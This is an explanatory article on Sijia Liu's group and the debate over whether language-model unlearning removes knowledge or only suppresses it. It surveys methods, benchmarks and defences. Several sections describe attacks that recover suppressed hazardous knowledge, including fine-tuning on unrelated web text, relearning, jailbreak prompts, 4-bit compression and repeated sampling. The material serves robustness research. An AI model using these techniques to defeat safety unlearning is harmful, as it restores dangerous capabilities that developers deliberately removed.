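# Sijia Liu and the debate over whether unlearning removes knowledge from language models

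## What it would mean for a language model to lose knowledge

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model lose chosen data or abilities without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew with the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers have since applied it to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The text used to train these models includes private details, copyrighted books and hazardous science. Researchers disagree about whether current methods remove any of this from a model or mostly keep the model from showing it.

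Sijia Liu, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, works on this problem. According to Liu's CV, Liu moved there from IBM Research in 2021 and was promoted in 2025. Schmidt Sciences' profile *Sijia Liu* lists Liu as Red Cedar Distinguished Associate Professor. Liu leads the OPTML (Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning) Group, which first worked on unlearning in image classifiers and image generators. In 2024 the group showed that image generators could still produce unsafe pictures after unlearning, and it has since extended the work to language models.

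A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them with every passage of text, so each fact ends up spread over many weights that also serve other facts. A company can erase a customer from a database by deleting a row, but nobody can cleanly locate a training example in the weights and cut it out, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A developer can delete a document from the training text before training starts, much as from a database, but finding everything to delete is hard. The Stanford researcher Ken Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example "Biden is the US president", a fact that appears in news articles, books and casual text messages all over the internet.

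### Exact and approximate unlearning

The surest way to remove data's influence from a model is to train a new one without that data. In unlearning research, the forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains the examples on which the model should perform as well as before. Exact unlearning means retraining on the retain set alone, or using a procedure with the same guarantee. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data rarely produce the same weights. An exact procedure must therefore produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would.

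One such procedure, SISA, splits the training data into N separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the model whose part held the data, which takes about one Nth of the computation needed to retrain them all. Ken Liu notes that the procedure is itself proof of unlearning, because the other models were never trained on the deleted data. But much of the strength of today's language models comes from training one very large model on all the text at once, which is a strong reason against splitting either the model or the data.

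The remaining approach is approximate unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the finished model's weights with a short round of further training, known as fine-tuning. This takes far less computation than retraining, but for language models it comes without a guarantee. Almost all the methods in dispute are of this kind.

### What the methods optimise

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, wrote down the usual form of the problem. The paper began as a preprint in February 2024, went through a revision that December and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025. Its objective has two parts:

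$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

θ is the model's weights, x is a prompt and y is a response. D_f is the forget set and D_r is the retain set. The loss ℓ is small when the model gives the response a high probability after the prompt, and 𝔼 is an average over the set. y_f is the response the developer wants after unlearning, in place of the original one. λ, which is zero or larger, sets the importance of keeping the rest of the model intact relative to forgetting.

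The choice of y_f matters a great deal. It can be a refusal such as "I don't know", although a model that learns to refuse too readily is less useful. It can also be a substitute, as when an early attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter replaced "Quidditch" with "Skyball". Liu and colleagues object that this makes forgetting hard to distinguish from making things up. Several popular methods specify no new response and use something else in the forget term.

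Gradient ascent is the simplest of these methods. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, where ordinary training would lower it, in the hope of reversing the original training. This often makes the model unusable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, attributed the problem to the prediction loss having no upper limit. Examples the model already fails to predict keep changing the weights as much as before, so the model drifts further from where it started until it produces gibberish on everything, which they call catastrophic collapse.

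Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse answers, which come from the forget set. The loss for each answer is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r is the probability the model now gives the answer divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive setting. As r falls towards zero, the loss levels off at zero and the updates to the weights shrink. As β approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent. On a test with invented biographies, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, whereas earlier methods had performed poorly when forgetting a tenth.

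Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) alters a language model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as text passes through the model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) choose one layer and a fixed random direction. On hazardous text, the forget term pulls that layer's activations towards a large vector in the random direction, leaving little that later layers can use. On harmless text, a second term keeps the activations close to those of the original model. Neither term depends on the model's answers, so RMU fits the equation above only loosely. In practice, Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it.

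Exact unlearning would produce a model retrained without the forget set. For a large language model, nobody has that retrained model to compare with, so none of these forget terms can measure the distance to it. Each method instead reduces a proxy, such as the probability of an answer or the order in a layer's activations, and a developer has to test how well that proxy substitutes for the distance.

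Three benchmarks supply many of the numbers in this debate:

- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, on which an unlearned model should do badly.
- TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers each, so that researchers can cheaply train a comparison model that never met the authors to be forgotten.
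- MUSE, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, uses the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles to check six things, among them verbatim recall, recall of facts, and whether an outsider can still tell that the model trained on the text.

WMDP and TOFU are still standard benchmarks. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) compares RMU, NPO and three other methods on WMDP, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's de facto testbed.

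RMU looks impressive on the benchmark it was introduced with. It cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge by only one point. Li and colleagues recognized that a model could also score low by keeping hazardous knowledge but declining to answer, so they trained a simple classifier to read the right answers off the activations. It did little better than chance. That rules out one easy way of recovering the knowledge, though a stronger method might still succeed.

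### A standard for genuine unlearning

In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning*, Liu and colleagues require unlearning to remove both the influence of the unwanted material and the abilities the model gained from it, which is a stricter standard than a low test score. These requirements matter to different people. An author whose book was in the training data wants its influence removed. Someone worried about bioweapons wants the model to be unable to help make them, regardless of which papers it learned from. The Harry Potter experiment had the second kind of goal, because it was meant to stop the model producing Potter material whether that material came from the novels, blog posts or newspapers.

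Unlearning also needs a scope, which separates what a model should forget from what it should keep. Liu and colleagues want researchers to test hard cases on both sides. Those within the scope include paraphrases, questions that take two steps to answer, and the same question in another language, since a model that forgets something in one language may still know it in another. Those outside the scope include closely related subjects, such as econometrics when the target is economics. Methods can easily remove too much. RMU, for example, also took away knowledge of introductory virology and basic computer security. Liu and colleagues admit that the right scope is often unclear because facts imply one another, and researchers may have to decide which abilities a model should keep.

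Their third demand, which they call authenticity, is that unlearning should hold up when someone tries to undo it. The attempt might be a jailbreak (a prompt built to make a model produce what it was trained to withhold) or a relearning attack (brief further training that brings the lost material back). The revised version cites several groups that had already recovered supposedly forgotten information in these ways. An average score over ordinary questions is weak evidence of authenticity, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

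By that measure, Liu and colleagues doubt methods that leave the weights alone, such as instructing the model to act as if it did not know something or putting a filter around it. They acknowledge a study in which such guardrails matched fine-tuning in the usual tests, but argue that these methods "may not yield genuinely unlearned models". They compare them with "obfuscated gradients", a problem found in research on image classifiers. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier typically follows its gradient, which shows what small change to a picture would do the most damage. Some defences garbled the gradient, so attacks failed and the classifiers looked safe until other researchers got around the garbling and exposed a weakness that had been there throughout.

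Liu and colleagues offer this as an analogy and ran no experiment to support it. It hardly needs one for filters and instructions, which leave the weights unchanged. The analogy is more troubling for methods that do change weights. RMU also garbles a signal on its way through the model, and it leaves most of the layers that process hazardous text unchanged. Liu and colleagues say that unlearning requires "deep" modifications, but an objective like the one above does not ensure that fine-tuning will make them.

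This is why they want certified unlearning, by analogy with proofs that no small change to an image can alter a classifier's output. A certificate would bound how far the altered model can differ from one retrained without the data. Such methods exist for small models, and Liu and colleagues leave extending them to LLMs as an open question. One obstacle is that a proof needs a precise forget set, which a request to forget a concept seldom includes. Another, which Ken Liu explains, is that different training sets can produce the same model. For example, if a set of points lies on a perfectly straight line, removing one point doesn't change the fitted line. An inspector who sees only the weights may therefore be unable to tell whether the disputed data was used in training, even if the developer really did retrain without it.

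### One fact in three conditions

Liu and colleagues reproduce an example from TOFU that illustrates the distinctions. The model is asked for the full name of the geology author born in Karachi on 30 June 1975. Before unlearning, it answers "Hina Ameen". After unlearning with NPO, it replies that the author's name is not mentioned and adds a stray fragment of a word.

Hina Ameen does not exist, so a researcher can train a model that never learned the name by leaving her profile out of the training data. Such a model will guess or reply that it doesn't know, and rewording the question will produce the right answer only by luck. If unlearning has removed the name from a second model, that model should behave the same way, and teaching it the name again should take as much training as teaching it any other new name. In a third model, the weights may still link Karachi and the date to the name,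 even though the usual question no longer produces it. A hint, a different phrasing or a few steps of training could then bring the name back.

Asking the question once cannot tell these models apart, and a refusal does not show whether the knowledge is gone. TOFU therefore also compares the probability the model gives to a reworded true answer with the probability it gives to false ones. If the model still favors the true answer, that suggests some knowledge remains. Unlearning can also go too far. Lee and colleagues point out that if it makes a text far less probable than comparable text the model never saw, this can reveal that the text was in the training data. A model that has lost its knowledge of Hina Ameen should give text about her roughly the same probability as comparable text about people it was never trained on.

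Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, reported the third condition in the model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote both that paper and *Rethinking Machine Unlearning*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford co-wrote the latter as well as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The builders of unlearning methods and their critics therefore overlap, and they agree that knowledge a model merely stops expressing has not been removed. They differ more in their expectations. Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning will be valuable for making language models trustworthy if the field changes its approach, while Bogen and colleagues doubt that it will ever deliver full compliance with the law.

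## Evidence that unlearned knowledge can be recovered

After unlearning, a model fails questions about the forgotten material, but a small change to the model can make it answer correctly again, even though the change supplies none of the missing facts. Critics conclude that the facts must still have been in the weights and that the method only suppressed them.

The main difficulty is showing that the method used to recover the knowledge didn't supply it. The usual method is a relearning attack, and a model trained on passages from the forget set may learn the facts again. To rule this out, researchers can train the model on unrelated text, or train it on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. They can also give the same training to a model that never saw the material and measure how much it learns. Many experiments lack these controls, and some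 well-known results look weaker as a result.

### Eight tests of the Harry Potter model

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made the "Who's Harry Potter" model from Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. They trained it to write "Skyball" instead of "Quidditch". To compute a score called Familiarity, they had the model continue a passage and GPT-4 grade how much the continuation revealed about the books. Unlearning cut this score by 77%, to about 0.09 out of 1. Lynch and colleagues then tested the model in eight ways.

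| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Familiarity stayed below the original model's, but the original also did badly |
| Two jailbreak prompts | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Opening lines or a summary of the books in the prompt | Familiarity rose |
| Fine-tuning on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books | With 8,000, Familiarity came close to the original model's starting score |
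| Trivia questions | The model beat the original on short answers and came close to it on two-option questions |
| Reading answers off the activations | As accurate as in the original on easy questions, somewhat less so on hard ones |
| Comparison with telling the original model to feign ignorance | Unlearning lowered Familiarity further |
| Related subjects, such as English mythology | Familiarity fell in four of five, an unwanted side effect |

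The model did well in other languages and against the feigned ignorance, and its Familiarity stayed below the original's under the same treatment. The fine-tuning result is weak evidence that the model had kept the knowledge. As Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, the first three books directly answer some of the test questions, so the model may have learned those answers again.

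The trivia result is stronger evidence because it involved no training. Familiarity scores are higher when a model uses the books' special vocabulary, which the unlearning method trained it to avoid. When Lynch and colleagues asked for facts in another format, the gap between the unlearned and original models mostly disappeared. However, the result covers only one model and one early unlearning method.

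### Relearning without the answers

Hu and colleagues designed their own attacks, which retrain models on text that omits the answers. In one, they made a small model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then retrained it on questions about those authors that left out one book by each. The model named the missing books again. In another, they retrained a model on Harry Potter text without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and it produced her name again. Both attacks worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

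For WMDP, the relearning text was general paragraphs based on public articles and contained no direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 graded the models' free-form answers from 1 to 10. The average grade rose from 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent to 6.2 after relearning. This result is harder to interpret because relevant answers score higher, and a few paragraphs about influenza could help any model write a relevant answer on the subject. Nobody had a comparable model that had never learned the hazardous material.

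Hu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from a toy experiment. They trained a model on lists of names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Retraining on lists that stopped at "Anthony" brought "Mark" back, although "Mark" appeared nowhere in the new data. This worked every time when the original data contained the pair seven times, but never when it contained the pair once. The pair can return because the forget loss makes each word less likely without breaking the link between words. Retraining on gibberish also restored the pair in 9% of trials.

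In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) took the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU and fine-tuned it on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. Its score on WMDP biology rose from 14.6% to 65.7%, against 66.3% before unlearning. They trained for 1,000 steps, but 100 were enough in most of their runs on a broader biology test. Some of the pages may well mention biology, but they are unlikely to have taught the model nearly every answer it had lost.

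The score of 14.6% is suspicious because guessing would give 25%. When the model did choose an option, it was right 39% of the time, which implies that it answered little more than a third of the questions. Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning had taught the model to filter out harmful questions. Li and colleagues had found that a simple classifier could not extract the answers from this model's activations, but the answers were evidently still in the weights.

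### Facts that cannot be inferred from one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose the true date had been 1949 and the training data had said so. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not be predictably different in the two cases. Formally,

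$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights and U is the unlearning procedure. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain it on 628 of them and test it on 157 others. Knowing when Pac-Man came out does not help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so retraining should not teach the model the facts in the test, though it can undo a general tendency not to output such facts.

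They tested this on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The facts included twentieth-century dates, academic subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This ratio was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in its original training. Guessing would give a much lower ratio, about 42% if the original model scores 60%. With RMU, the model recovered the dates after retraining even when unlearning was so strong that accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%.

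The exception was a set of invented people's birth years, which Deeb and Roger first taught the model by fine-tuning. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% after retraining, so the facts were close to independent. RMU again failed to remove them, but for the other two methods the recovery ratio was below 35%, which is not much better than guessing. Deeb and Roger had reported recovery here too in an earlier version of the paper, but some names in the data appeared twice with different birthdays. They fixed the data after a reviewer asked about duplicates, and the result changed.

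This exception makes the other results more credible, since it shows that retraining does not bring facts back automatically. It also casts doubt on benchmarks such as TOFU, in which researchers teach a model new facts and then try to remove them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easier to reverse, although they tested only one dataset of this kind.

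They also checked that their attack can find knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might still escape detection. The attack also needs separate facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

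### Why unrelated training brings facts back

Hu and colleagues found that relearning worked better when the new text was related to the forgotten text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They made a model forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded like those in the test.

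After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining the model on questions about the same authors restored none of their names, even though the questions contained them, while retraining on questions about other authors restored forgotten names after a few updates. Only an exact full name counted as a success, and the model could hardly have learned one from questions about somebody else. This is among the clearest evidence that the names had stayed in the weights.

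Yoon and colleagues also found that the names probably returned because unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase that introduces each answer, "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names themselves less. Once the model could produce the phrase again, the name followed, much as "Mark" followed "Anthony". When they paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 steps of unlearning. Paraphrasing stops this attack, but another might still recover the names.

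Their results on Harry Potter are less decisive. Training on meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as training on text about the books for the same number of steps. But the score counted words shared with the original model's answers, so some of the gain may have come from similar phrasing rather than recovered knowledge.

### Compression as a control

Compression requires no relearning data, so it avoids the problem such data creates. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, and at 4 bits each weight can take only 16 values. Rounding adds no facts, so anything specific that the compressed model reliably recalls must already have been in the full model.

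In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a study from Liu's group for a February 2027 conference, Fan, Wang and colleagues tested NPO and RMU. The MUSE scores below measure recall of facts, out of 100. For WMDP, the score on forgotten material is the share of correct answers, and the retained score comes from a test of general knowledge.

| Benchmark and method | Forgotten material, full → 4-bit | Retained material, full → 4-bit |
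|---|---|---|
| MUSE (Harry Potter), NPO | 2.10 → 30.30 | 55.31 → 48.79 |
| MUSE (Harry Potter), RMU | 24.44 → 8.16 | 59.55 → 25.84 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.28 → 0.28 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| WMDP, RMU | 0.27 → 0.26 | 0.60 → 0.56 |

NPO had left Harry Potter facts in the weights. Compression probably brought them back because unlearning had moved many weights by less than one rounding step, so rounding cancelled the change. The finer 8-bit rounding left the score at 2.12, which is consistent with this explanation. RMU's lower score after compression is not evidence of better forgetting, because the model also lost more than half of its score on the retained material.

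The flat WMDP scores are much weaker evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland also applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Fan and colleagues used, and fine-tuning on web pages raised its WMDP biology score from 10.8% to 72.0%, compared with 71.0% for the original model. Recovering a fact through compression shows that it was still in the model, but compression can miss knowledge that another attack recovers almost completely.

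The mixed result also casts some doubt on the idea that fine-tuned knowledge is easy to remove. Models in MUSE learn the books through fine-tuning before unlearning them, much as Deeb and Roger's model learned the birthdays, but the knowledge of the books came back. Fan and colleagues conclude that the effect of compression depends on both the benchmark and the unlearning objective, so a single figure such as 30.30 does not describe unlearning in general.

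### Attacks through questions alone

Someone without access to the weights can still try to recover the knowledge with different prompts. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which RMU resisted many automated jailbreaks but failed against ones written by people. Liu's standard of authenticity is meant to detect this weakness.

Doshi and Stickland report that rewording or translating prompts, or adding worked examples, raised accuracy by as much as 1,750%, from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below what random guessing would score. The prompts may have done little more than get the model to choose an option. Doshi and Stickland's fine-tuning results are far better evidence that knowledge survived.

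An attacker can also ask the same question many times. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, whereas most unlearning tests take the likeliest word every time. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, a paper that Liu co-wrote, score the most revealing of k answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\big]$$

Reisizadeh and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the forgotten answer. On the TOFU benchmark, with the least restrictive sampling they tried, the score for a model unlearned with NPO rose from 0.206 for one answer to 0.745 for the best of 128. They take such results to mean that current unlearning methods give only an illusion of forgetting.

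Their own control is evidence against so strong a reading. The score of a model retrained without the forgotten authors rose from 0.169 to 0.622 with repeated sampling, although it had no knowledge of them to reveal. Lucky guesses and lenient scoring must account for much of the increase, and at 128 answers NPO scores only about 0.12 higher than the retrained model. When asked in a test on news articles which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, the retrained model also produced the right answer, 669, within 64 attempts. Repeated sampling exposes answers that a single attempt misses, but a comparison with retraining is needed to tell how many of them unlearning failed to remove.

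NPO's score on WMDP, by contrast, did not rise with more attempts. But the model wrote gibberish when asked open questions, and when Reisizadeh and colleagues added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to the options, it chose that more than 90% of the time. A model this badly damaged can score low even if it still has the knowledge, which may also help explain why compression left NPO's WMDP score unchanged.

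### Traces inside the model

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why a model's failure to state a fact is poor evidence that the fact was removed. The paper divides a model into a backbone, which turns text into internal representations, and a decoder, which turns those representations into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can reduce what the output reveals about it almost to nothing. But the paper's lower bound on how much the representations still contain about the fact depends only on the backbone, so no change to the decoder can lower it. How far this applies to an unlearning method depends on how much the method changes the backbone.

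Liu's group has found another kind of trace in unlearned models. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect whether a model had undergone unlearning, using either the model's text or the scores it gives to possible next words. They report over 90% accuracy even with prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. Detecting unlearning does not show that the forgotten facts survived, but an attacker could use the classifier to find models whose unlearning is worth trying to reverse.

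## The repairs proposed by Liu's group and how well they hold

Liu's group accepts that further training can undo unlearning, and it has tried to make unlearning resistant to this. One of its repairs addresses a weakness in the usual objective, which makes the forget loss low only at the exact weights where training stops. A low forget loss means the model has stopped giving the unwanted answers, but at slightly different weights it may still give them, and an attacker only has to move the model to those weights.

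### Unlearning against an opponent

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as the move of an opponent. The developer picks the weights θ. The opponent then adds a small shift δ, choosing the one that raises the forget loss most, and the developer has to pick θ with that reply in mind:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\;+\;\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

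Here ℓ_f is the forget loss, ℓ_r is the loss on the retain set, and ρ is the maximum length of the shift. Adversarial training of image classifiers has the same form, except that the adversary changes the image rather than the model.

Nobody can search through every possible shift of billions of weights. Over a very short distance, though, the loss behaves almost like a straight slope, and its gradient points directly uphill. The worst shift is therefore a step of length ρ along the gradient:

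$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2}$$

Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With ρ = 0.01, the worst shift is (0.006, 0.008). It raises the loss by about 3 × 0.006 + 4 × 0.008 = 0.05, which is ρ times the length of the gradient. In general,

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2$$

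Minimizing this sum lowers both the forget loss and its steepness. If the gradient were (0.3, 0.4), the same opponent could add only 0.005. Training therefore favours flat regions, where a small change to the weights makes little difference to what the model has forgotten. Other researchers had devised this technique, called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), to help models perform well on new data.

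At each step, the algorithm computes the forget gradient, moves the weights by the worst shift, computes the gradient again there, and uses that second gradient to update the original weights. This takes one extra gradient computation on the forget data and avoids the second derivatives that an exact solution would need.

### How much recovery it prevents

Fan, Jia and colleagues used NPO to make Zephyr-7B unlearn the biology part of WMDP, once with SAM and once without. They then trained both models on a few passages from the forget set. They report effectiveness, which is one minus accuracy on the biology questions; the table gives accuracy instead. Guessing gives 25%, and the original model scored about 64%.

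| Training after unlearning | NPO | NPO+SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 passages, once | 43% | 30% |
| 20 passages, three times | 63% | 41% |
| 40 passages, once | 61% | 50% |
| 60 passages, once | 63% | 55% |

SAM slows recovery without preventing it. Even a light attack, one pass through 60 passages, restores about three quarters of the accuracy the protected model lost. SAM lowers the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, only slightly further, from 0.44 to 0.42.

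The gain also depends on the underlying unlearning method. With RMU, accuracy after 20 passages was 58% with SAM and 61% without. Fan and colleagues attribute this small gain to RMU changing only three layers, while an attacker can change all of them. When they let the simulated attacker change more layers, the model became more resistant.

On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, both NPO models had a verbatim recall score of zero before relearning. Relearning raised the score to 67.5 for the model without SAM and 58.4 for the one with it. The original model scored 99.6 before unlearning. Fan and colleagues also tried other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging it over random shifts or averaging the weights from several points in training. All of them helped on WMDP, and SAM generally helped most.

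### What a bound on small shifts can promise

The limit ρ applies to all the weights together. A shift of length 0.01, spread evenly over 7 billion weights, changes each by about 0.0000001. Ordinary fine-tuning can move a model further than that in a single step. Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem would therefore not guarantee resistance to an attacker who takes a hundred steps. The resistance in the table must come from the loss staying fairly flat well beyond the radius, which the objective does not ensure.

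On the Harry Potter test, raising the radius ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the score from 35.5 to 23.9 on material the model was meant to keep. Verbatim recall after relearning fell further, to 53.0, but recall of facts was slightly higher than with the smaller radius.

No fixed radius can protect against an opponent who keeps training, because enough training can teach the material to any model. Fan and colleagues also had no comparison model that had never learned the WMDP material, so their results show that SAM beats plain NPO but not how far it falls short of removal.

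### Later training on unrelated tasks

Many people who fine-tune a model have no wish to restore what it forgot. A company might train one to sort news stories and bring back hazardous knowledge by accident. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, a paper Liu co-wrote, address this case by adding a penalty to the unlearning objective:

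$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_w\,\ell(w\circ\theta;D)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|_2^2$$

ℓ_u is the whole unlearning objective, with its forget and retain terms. D is a dataset for some unrelated task, ℓ is the loss on that task, and w is a multiplier applied to the model's output and fixed at 1. The gradient measures how quickly the task loss would change if w moved slightly away from 1. A large value means that the task still pulls on the model. By penalizing it, Wang and colleagues look for weights that forget the hazardous material and also sit near a resting point for the other task, so that later training has less reason to disturb them. They borrow the penalty from invariant risk minimization, a technique for finding models that work across different training settings. It is a crude stand-in for fine-tuning, since w is one number and fine-tuning can change billions.

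It nevertheless worked well in their tests. They used only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the penalty. They then fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr models on six tasks, including classifying news and judging the sentiment of film reviews. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over the six tasks and over three points during training.

| Method | Biology accuracy before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning |
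|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32% | 58% |
| RMU with invariance | 32% | 35% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% |
| NPO with invariance | 44% | 44% |

The models learned the new tasks about as well with the penalty as without it. Using three datasets for the penalty gave no further benefit, and the forget set worked less well than GSM8K. That makes sense, because a penalty based on the forget set conflicts with the unlearning.

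Wang and colleagues also compared the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning moved the weights. After NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the change from unlearning, with a cosine of −0.41 between the two movements (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). With the invariance penalty, the cosine was 0.09, so the movements were nearly perpendicular. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method matched the average robustness of TAR, which simulates tampering attacks during training, and took about two hours compared with TAR's five days.

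The penalty gives less protection against deliberate relearning. One pass through 60 forget examples raised RMU's accuracy to 64% without the invariance penalty and 46% with it. With SAM instead, it rose only to 40%. But in the group's earlier SAM paper, which used the same model and benchmark, RMU with SAM had reached 60% after one pass through the same number of examples. NPO with SAM shows a similar gap, 46% in one paper and 55% in the other. Plain RMU and plain NPO ended within a point of each other in both papers, so the attacks were probably about equally strong, and the difference may come from how each team tuned the unlearning and SAM. Wang and colleagues certainly used a gentler NPO. It left the MMLU score at 0.57, compared with 0.58 for the original Zephyr, while the NPO in the SAM paper lowered it to 0.44.

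### A benchmark of twelve methods

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, which the group first released in October 2025, compares twelve methods, including both of the group's repairs. Fan and colleagues ran every method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP biology and tested the model with both multiple-choice questions and questions it had to answer in its own words. A second language model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer.

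Multiple-choice scores overstated the success of unlearning. On those tests, the NPO and RMU models had almost the same accuracy, close to guessing. With written answers instead of multiple choice, the NPO model answered 2% of the questions correctly and the RMU model 16%, compared with 70% for the original model. The ELM model, which was trained to respond as a novice in the subject would, still answered 38% correctly. These percentages depend on the judge, but two other judges ranked the main groups of methods similarly.

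As in the repeated-sampling tests, damage accounted for some of the low scores. When Fan and colleagues asked about the risks of obtaining virus particles, both unlearned models chose the same wrong option. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated the fragment "@nate", and the RMU model produced "it is not the way it is added by someone". NPO had lowered the scores of all four options together, while RMU had mostly changed their order.

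The damage from NPO extends beyond biology. In a follow-up on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the NPO model solved none of the GSM8K problems, while the RMU model solved 90%. The NPO model still scored 0.72 on MMLU, close to the RMU model's 0.76, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice tests would have missed its failure at school mathematics.

Fan and colleagues attacked the twelve models by training them on the forget set, training them on unrelated tasks, and using adversarial prompts. Methods with a robust design usually held up better than the methods they extended, often against attacks they were not designed to resist. This was true of SAM, the invariance penalty and TAR, but RMU+LAT did not consistently improve on RMU. It adds latent adversarial training (LAT), in which the developer disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to keep forgetting anyway. Fan and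 colleagues think RMU+LAT protects the model only locally, and their plots show that the forget loss is irregular around the RMU+LAT model's weights but smooth around the TAR model's.

How well unlearning holds depends as much on the kind of attack as on the unlearning method. On Qwen2.5-14B, unrelated training left RMU's biology accuracy at 32–36% and brought NPO's to 53–70%. After relearning on the forget set, RMU's accuracy was higher than NPO's, at 79% compared with 69%. Robustness to adversarial prompts correlated more closely with robustness to relearning than with robustness to unrelated training.

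NPO and its relatives also resisted adversarial prompts better than plain RMU did. Fan and colleagues suggest that this may be because these methods degrade the model's text generation, which leaves less for a prompt to bring out. That makes one of the more striking results for SAM harder to interpret. In the 2025 paper, adversarial prompts recovered much of what NPO had suppressed but had no effect on NPO+SAM. The paper attributes this to smoothing and has some evidence for it. Plain NPO barely changed the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and the smoothed versions changed them more. But NPO+SAM scored 0% on the benchmark's open questions, as would be expected whether the model had forgotten the subject or could hardly write about it.

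### Tests by other groups

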